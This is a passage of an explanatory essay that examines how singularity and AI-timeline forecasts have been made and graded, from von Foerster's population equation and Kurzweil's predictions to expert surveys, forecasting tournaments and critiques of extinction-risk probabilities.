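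It is debatable whether the forecast was unconditional. Just below the paper's title, von Foerster and his students wrote that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". They wanted people to prevent this by halving the birth rate, which SciTechDaily reports is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. On this reading, their prediction was conditional, and the condition stopped holding. But they also wrote, without stating a condition, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

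Von Foerster and his co-authors may also have been partly joking. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern reports from von Foerster's papers that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to a letter he took for criticism, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography nonetheless cited the equation for decades, usually at face value.

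### Other curves, other dates

Von Foerster and his students claimed that their formula would have worked long before 1960. They said that, with the population figures of their own times, Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. In 2019, Scott Alexander made a similar claim about the world economy. He plotted its doubling time and thought that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian could have extended the line to an infinity around the early twenty-first century.

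Later work casts doubt on this agreement between the centuries. Birchenall calculated that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends since the beginning of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, needed two curves to fit figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The first fits the data up to about 1700 and reaches infinity in 3130. After that, growth became about four times as fast, which he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. The second curve, fitted to data from 1700 to 2000, reaches infinity in 2030. On his figures, someone who extended the trend in 1700 would have arrived at a date more than a thousand years later than the one the second curve gives.

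His second date is close to von Foerster's, but the data don't determine it precisely. A steeper curve with a later date can look much the same as a shallower one with an earlier date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the formula, gives a reasonable fit with k = 1.17 and a singularity around 2100. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years covered only the scatter of the points around his curve, not the possibility that he had chosen the wrong kind of curve, which turned out to be the larger error.

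Yakovenko plotted 1/N against time to find out when growth stopped being hyperbolic. When k is 1, hyperbolic growth gives a straight line that reaches zero at the singular date. The data follow this line until about 2000 and then curve above it. Alexander put the break at about 1960, because the world economy's doubling time stopped falling then. The two dates are compatible because a change in the growth rate takes decades to show up in the total.

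Yakovenko also modified the formula so that N reaches a peak instead of infinity. He forecasts a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The maximum already looks too low, since Popular Science's figure is 8.3 billion, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The fall is even less plausible, because world population would have to shrink by an average of 75 million a year. About 132 million people are now born each year and 62 million die, so even if deaths rose by half, births would have to drop below 20 million. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko took the shape of his peak from physics, and it fits past population well, but it doesn't account for how quickly births can fall.

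The same exercise with AI has produced a date in 2034. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from 2026, fits hyperbolas to five series, including the test scores and cost of language models and the number of research papers that mention "emergent" behaviour. When the post fits all five together, the best date is always infinitely far away, so a program that must return a date gives the latest one it is allowed to try. Only the count of papers curves towards a particular date. The post concludes that people's excitement is accelerating while the machines improve at a steady pace. The evidence for steady improvement is weak because some of the series have very few points (one has two). But the method is a useful check on any singularity date obtained from a curve, because it tests whether a straight line would have fitted just as well.

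### The dates of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Other forecasters relied more on judgment than on a fitted curve. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. No such machine appeared, but one failure doesn't contradict a probability a little above a half. If he meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

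Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "in thirty years" for thirty years.

Most of Vinge's window has passed, but that alone doesn't make arrival in the remaining years unlikely. Suppose that "surprised" meant a 5% chance before 2005 and a 5% chance after 2030, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 through 2030. If the event hasn't happened by the start of 2027, the four years left in the window hold about 14% of the original probability, and all later dates hold 5%. Without any other evidence, someone who started with those figures should then put the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at about 73%. It is harder to say what would count as arrival, because computers already do many things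 better than any human, and Vinge did not say how many such things, or which ones, would amount to greater-than-human intelligence.

Kurzweil's main dates are 2029, when he expects a machine to pass for human in conversation, and 2045 for the Singularity. The first prediction can be checked under the terms of a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, with the winnings going to charity. Three judges will each interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours per interview. The computer must persuade at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the volunteers. These rules will produce a clear winner even if people dispute whether this is a good test of intelligence.

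The 2045 date has no comparable test. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. There is no agreed unit for measuring that. Economic growth could be used as a measure instead. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, Kurzweil was reluctant to forecast output from his ideas in that book, though he had offered a quantitative theory of growth in his 2001 essay.

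The list of milestones that Korotayev fitted has the same problem. His formula implies between four and five new milestones from 2000 to the start of 2026, each comparable to the arrival of the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. An enthusiast could easily name five from that period, though a sceptic could count only one.

### How people graded Kurzweil

The dates of some of Kurzweil's less dramatic predictions have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct because they had come true or would within a year or two, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. Adding the first two groups gives a success rate of 86%. The journalist Alex Knapp assessed a shorter list for *Forbes* in 2012 and found most of the predictions on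 it wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, organised a larger check in 2013. He divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers from the online forum LessWrong to grade them. A little over 40% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". In a similar later check of the predictions for 2019, about a quarter of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and roughly half were "false".

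The gap between 86% and about 40% is too large to be explained by a few hard cases. Part of it comes from how the graders divided the text, since one sentence can contain an easy prediction and a difficult one, and part comes from credit for near misses. Kurzweil predicted that most text would be dictated to a computer by 2009, which was nowhere near true. He also predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations per second. When critics pointed out that none existed, he replied that Google's machines together were a supercomputer and could manage it. There would have been less room for dispute if he had specified in 1999 whether a network of separate machines counted.

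None of these grades measures how much skill the predictions required. A forecaster could have scored well by predicting that computers would get smaller and more people would carry them. Measuring skill would have required comparing Kurzweil's predictions with others made in 1999 by a simple method, such as extending recent trends. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration. The drop between the 2009 and 2019 grades does suggest that his forecasts became less accurate the further ahead he looked, as the forecasts of borders did in Tetlock's 25-year study.

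### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

One forecaster's record may not be typical. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used the institute's collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year and compared it with the year the forecaster made it.

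Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of forecasters, whenever they wrote, expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years later. They found no good evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Their best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed, which would suggest that the experts knew nothing useful about the date.

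This comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the published data had no column for whether somebody was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether the prediction rested on expert authority, counting the 62 cases marked in it as "experts" and the other 33 as "non-experts". Several people, including Good and Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had sometimes given reasons for a date and sometimes just stated one. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people working specifically on human-level AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

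The error doesn't affect the finding about 15 to 25 years, but that finding is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it sounds. Suppose someone thinks the chance of success is about 3.4% every year, regardless of past failures. Success then always has an even chance of coming within the next 20 years, so they can say "twenty years" in both 1970 and 1990 without contradicting themselves. They would be wrong only if success took much longer than that rate makes likely. At that rate, the chance of two 20-year periods without success is one in four, so 40 years of failure would be only weak evidence against a single forecaster.

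The collection is also not a fair sample. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who expect it in three centuries. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), argued that later writers had exaggerated the history of failure. He found that the boldest optimism was mostly confined to the years from 1956 to 1973, and that afterwards few experts treated human-level AI as only a decade or two away. So the record shows that some early researchers were much too confident, but it can't give the share of all expert opinion that was wrong. (The next section deals with surveys, which at least ask people who would not have volunteered a date.)

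### Checking a scenario before its final date

A forecast of a singularity in 2045 can be tested sooner if it says what should happen first. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, describes events almost month by month. In it, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027, take over AI research during the year and reach superintelligence around its end. This is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Even at publication, some of the five writers thought later dates more likely and treated 2027 as one plausible year.

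In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario AI 2027. Progress on the quantitative predictions had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of 2025, but the best scores that summer were around 75%. If all later progress also moved at 65% of the predicted speed, superhuman programmers would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in the spring of 2028, and superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029.

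It is better to grade a forecast on how closely the pace of events matches it than to mark it pass or fail, since a story with hundreds of details is almost certain to get some of them wrong. But the forecasters chose how to combine their own measures, and the predictions without numbers left more room for generous grading.

In the scenario, AI systems speed up AI research only modestly in 2025, and the explosion depends on what happens when they do nearly all of it. The 2025 grades therefore mostly measure how well the forecasters extended existing trends. Someone who expects the same trends but thinks research will run into other bottlenecks could have made nearly identical predictions for 2025. The scenario could be right about that year and wrong about the explosion, or the reverse. Stretching the later dates by the same factor also assumes that AI-driven progress will be delayed in proportion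 to ordinary progress.

### What a missed date refutes

A missed date shows that at least one of the forecaster's assumptions was wrong, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906).

Von Foerster's forecast is fairly easy to judge because people could check its parts separately. They counted births and deaths and found that the birth rate had fallen even though food was plentiful. This evidence refutes both the date and the curve, since no choice of constants makes growth both accelerate without end and slow down from the 1960s. It does not refute the idea that more people produce more inventions. Alexander keeps that idea and, like Davidson, attributes the end of accelerating economic growth to falling birth rates.

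The ultraintelligent machine that Good predicted had not arrived by 2000, but the reason might have been slow computers, too little money, missing ideas or an obstacle that no machine will ever overcome. Only such an obstacle would refute the intelligence explosion itself.

A believer can therefore keep the idea after any missed date. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for when this is reasonable. He said that scientists protect a theory's central claims by changing the assumptions around them, and that they are entitled to do so. A change is progressive if it predicts something new and observers then confirm some of it. If scientists keep making changes that only accommodate known facts, the theory is degenerating. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed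 that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. This change was progressive, because in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

The physicist Sergei Kapitza's forecast of world population is a clear example of a rescue. According to Yakovenko, Kapitza predicted in 1996 that the yearly increase in population would be largest around 2007, and later moved the peak to 2000, after the increase had already started to fall. The revised forecast therefore predicted nothing new. Yakovenko's own revision does better on the first part of Lakatos's test, because it forecasts a peak and a steep decline that few demographers expect, but it will probably fail the second part.

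Alexander's explanation also yields a new prediction, that growth will accelerate again once machines can do the work of researchers. But he doesn't say how many machines this would take or how much faster growth would be, so if growth didn't accelerate, a defender could always say that more machines were needed. The later dates implied by the *AI 2027* grading are easier to judge. If the forecasters attach new intermediate predictions to those dates and the predictions come true, they will have learned something from the first year's errors, whereas only postponing the dates again each winter would repeat what Kapitza did.

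Successful predictions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Von Foerster's formula was within 6% of the actual world population in 1990, even though the mechanism behind it had already broken down. If a computer passes Kapor's test in 2029, Kurzweil will have won his bet, but a machine that can pass for human in conversation may still be unable to improve its own design, which his prediction of a singularity in 2045 requires.

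## Expert probabilities for AI events and what they rest on

Forecasters who give a singularity a probability instead of a date often split it into stages and estimate each one. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen took three stages from Vinge's essay:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
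- C: the result transforms the world.

C requires B and B requires A, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

For each factor, Nielsen chose the range he thought a reasonable person could defend, and a narrower range for a moderate person:

| | A | B given A | C given B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reasonable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Highest reasonable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
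| Lowest moderate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Highest moderate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |

Nielsen thought that putting A at 0.01 would require a deep insight into how human thought works, which nobody has, and that putting it at 0.99 would leave no room for an unknown obstacle or a collapse of civilisation. One commenter asked whether this reasoning would also give a respectable probability to "tea-cups in the sky". Nielsen replied that there are good reasons to give a teapot orbiting Saturn a tiny probability, because it would have had to travel on one of very few spacecraft, all with tight weight limits.

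That addresses the teapot example, but ignorance alone doesn't justify a minimum probability of 0.1. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and says 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

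### How many steps to count

An anonymous commenter objected that Nielsen's answer depended on how many steps he chose to name. The commenter split the scenario into smaller steps, asking separately whether computer hardware would improve for long enough, whether somebody would have both the right hardware and the right software, and whether the owners would let the machine run until it had learned something. With eight steps, each given a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the overall probability would range from one in 100 million to 43%.

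Nielsen replied that an extra step can't change the probability of the final event. Putting a step B′ between B and C splits P(C given B) into two factors, P(B′ given B) and P(C given B′), whose product must be the same as before. If the steps get smaller, their probabilities have to rise. As an example, he put four extra steps between building a human-level computer and letting it run freely, each with a probability of 0.5. Their product is 1/16, which implies a probability of more than 93% that people who had built such a machine would keep it locked up. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked up for long, so the probabilities of 0.5 must have been too low.

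This is correct, but the commenter could use the same reasoning against Nielsen's own three steps. If A has a probability of at least 0.1 and consists of three equally likely smaller steps, each of them must have a probability of at least 0.46. So 0.1 can't be the right minimum for every step someone names. Another commenter pointed out that people's estimates rarely obey the equation, and that a consistent bias adds more error with every step. He thought it better to ask people directly about C.

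This method failed famously in August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver saw six stages ahead and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. According to titotal, the most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between the stages. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is 50%, but if he survives it, he is probably strong, so his chances at later stages are much higher. His chance of surviving all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%, whereas multiplying six 50% chances together gives 1.6%.

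The same could happen with machine intelligence. If people build a human-level machine sooner than expected, that suggests intelligence is easier to engineer than they had thought, which should raise the probability of the next step.

### Ten steps to less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a longer chain. They were writing for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, and their event was AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

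| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for the systems to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running a system costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and mass-produce them | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
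| Harm caused by AI doesn't delay it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

The method is sound as long as the conditional estimates are good, but with ten factors small errors compound. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%, and few people can tell whether their confidence in a step is 80% or 90%. A reader of the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, asked what the first 60% estimate covered. The argument for it drew on many ways complicated projects go wrong, yet later steps also allowed for the algorithms being too slow. If the 60% already includes that possibility, the calculation counts some failures twice.

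The 0.4% figure is also not an estimate of an intelligence explosion, because Good's loop could run in a laboratory that owns no robots and pays far more than $25 an hour. Removing the robot and cost steps and leaving the other numbers unchanged raises the product to about 4%.

Adding detail to the description of an event can raise people's estimates of its probability. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the year ahead. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but its average estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14%. The invasion gave a plausible reason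 for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is one way to correct this mistake.

But a list can also distort an estimate. For *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students what share of deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. Naming specific causes had brought more of them to mind. Similarly, a list of ten things that could stop AGI may make failure seem more likely, and a list of ten routes to AGI would probably make success seem more likely.

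### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four large surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The survey team contacted people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Each person asked about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

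They asked about two events that sound almost the same. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not employers have adopted it. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

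| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 figures for occupations come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the response rate was 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

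An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' dates for occupations were 56 to 104 years later than their dates for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Unlike people asked about tasks, they also weren't told to assume that science continues without major disruption. At least one of the two dates must be a badly wrong estimate of when machines will be able to do everything people are paid for.

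Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. The researchers asked half the respondents for the year by which machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally.

In the 2023 questions about extinction, a narrower event received a higher probability than a broader one, as in the study of diplomatic relations. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and gave a median of 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves,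 but the medians can't both be right. In the 2024 survey, the median for the broader question was also 10%.

Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion. They described an argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median probability of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 20%, rising to 80% within thirty years. In a chain like Nielsen's, someone could multiply the 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 with this 20%, which gives a 10% chance that an explosion follows within two years. Replacing the 20% with the even chance that the argument is right gives 25%.

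All three medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the predicted date for machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier between the last two surveys. Perhaps researchers had learned little from progress in AI about what would happen after machines reached human level. Or perhaps many gave a round number to express a vague feeling that hadn't changed.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

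AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, brought experts together with superforecasters. Over several months they gave probabilities, explained them and tried to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

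| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their field.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Yet across all the short-term questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was not clearly related to how dangerous they thought AI was. The experts' better forecasts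 about AI are some reason to take their view of its speed more seriously. Those forecasts are much weaker support for the experts' view of extinction risk, which depends on what advanced AI would do and how people would respond.

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought sceptics and worried forecasters together in 2023 to find out why they disagreed. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but the best one was expected to narrow it by only about 1 point. They were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm of some kind within a thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%, so most of their disagreement was about what would happen this century.

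The most extreme framing effect appeared in a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament. titotal reports that the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The researchers later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median became 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The percentage format may have prompted answers above 1%, and the lightning example may have prompted tiny ones. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the public, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but nobody has shown by how much.

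Some answers may still be useful despite framing effects and disagreement of this size. The average of many noisy guesses can be close to the truth if their errors point in different directions. But if a question's wording pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, a larger survey only measures the distorted answer more precisely.

### What the 2026 panel forecast

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions every month to a fixed panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

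In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

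It would be easy to report this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the date assumes that the event happens before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (This is only approximate, because the medians may belong to different people.)

Asking what the panel will agree on gives the question a clear answer, but the forecast is then about opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question about what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert predicted 23%, and the institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After criticism from titotal, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

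Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with events. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a system can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the survey began on April 20, 2026, the highest figure for any system was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey began, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, about double the earlier figure. This is only one model, but the result is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's judgment, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

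### The small print on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a track record, relies on detailed criteria for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters had together given a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The criteria for parity are based on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but consider the definition so weak that the forecast hardly matters for policy, because exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers.

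Another Metaculus question, about the first general AI system, has stricter criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A system that was ready to replace most office workers could still fail to qualify because it couldn't assemble the car.

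As with Davidson's figures for AGI, neither probability can stand in for that of an intelligence explosion.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on probabilities of extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and think companies may find them useful. But a government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may think the danger is imaginary. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The state owes those people an explanation, which the forecaster has to supply. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

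The first way to support a probability is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers. Choosing a different set of past accidents might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. People have proposed comparing extinction from AI with animal extinctions, industrial accidents and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

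A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from their counts of small impacts, and can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would ruin harvests everywhere. No theory of technology and government is nearly as reliable. Some researchers have used the brain's computing power to estimate how much AGI needs, but those estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address the question of control.

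That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations forecasters gave in the Persuasion Tournament and found speculation that anyone might offer. One forecaster suggested that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better.

Forecasters who can't explain a judgment can still point to a good record, but that record may not make people believe a forecast about a very different kind of event. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, hardly anybody would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think reciprocal scoring avoids this problem.

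Narayanan and Kapoor also think the numbers are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate when they add that an unsure forecaster will report the top of their range because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is about half the top of the range and 50 times the bottom, but it is also the fair price for a bet.

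The argument is strongest against a single precise figure. When the middle half of AI experts' estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%, a minister can't tell a doubtful citizen that the evidence shows 3%. The argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore all such estimates, because weak evidence can still make some numbers hard to defend. Davidson's base rates, for instance, are too rough to distinguish a 5% chance of AGI from a 15% chance, but they count against one in a million.

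### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone estimates rare events well, because a forecaster can wildly overestimate them without damaging a record that consists mostly of everyday events. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, they see the first forecaster's better record as no reason to prefer the 1% estimate.

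They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They find that each must answer about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of the better average score.

These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, which makes most of the difference between their scores luck. If they answer the same questions, as everyone can in a tournament, they get identical scores on the 99% of questions with true probabilities of at least 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference.

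Let d be F's average advantage per question, and v the variance of the difference between one of F's scores and one of G's. A normally distributed quantity has a 95% chance of being above zero when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Since 1.645² is about 2.7, the number of questions needed is roughly

N = 2.7 × v/d².

Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01, and take a question whose true probability p is below it. On the logarithmic score, G does worse than F by about ε − p if the event doesn't happen and better by ln(ε/p) if it does. Averaged over all questions, including those on which they agree, the losses come to ε²/2 and the gains to ε²/4. So d = ε²/4, and v turns out to be about ε²/4 as well, which gives N = 2.7 × 4/ε², or about 110,000. The same method gives the other figures:

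| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage d | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance v, different questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Questions needed, different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Variance v, same questions | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
| Questions needed, same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |

Narayanan and Kapoor left out constant factors, so their figures are lower than the ones given here for different questions. With the same questions, the number falls by a factor of about 20,000 on the logarithmic score and more than 20 million on the Brier score. The normal approximation is crude, since only five or six of the very unlikely events will happen among 110,000 questions, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

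That is still far more questions than any panel of people will answer. But G's error is also very small. On the questions where it matters, G says 1% when the true probability averages 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about people who say 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and those people are much easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that result had about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) by their own figures. A tournament could ask 300 such questions, but exposing someone who says 1 in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000.

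Tournaments can show whether forecasters tend to greatly overestimate rare events, as long as the organisers ask about enough of them, but they can't show whether forecasters do the same with AI.

### Declining to give a number

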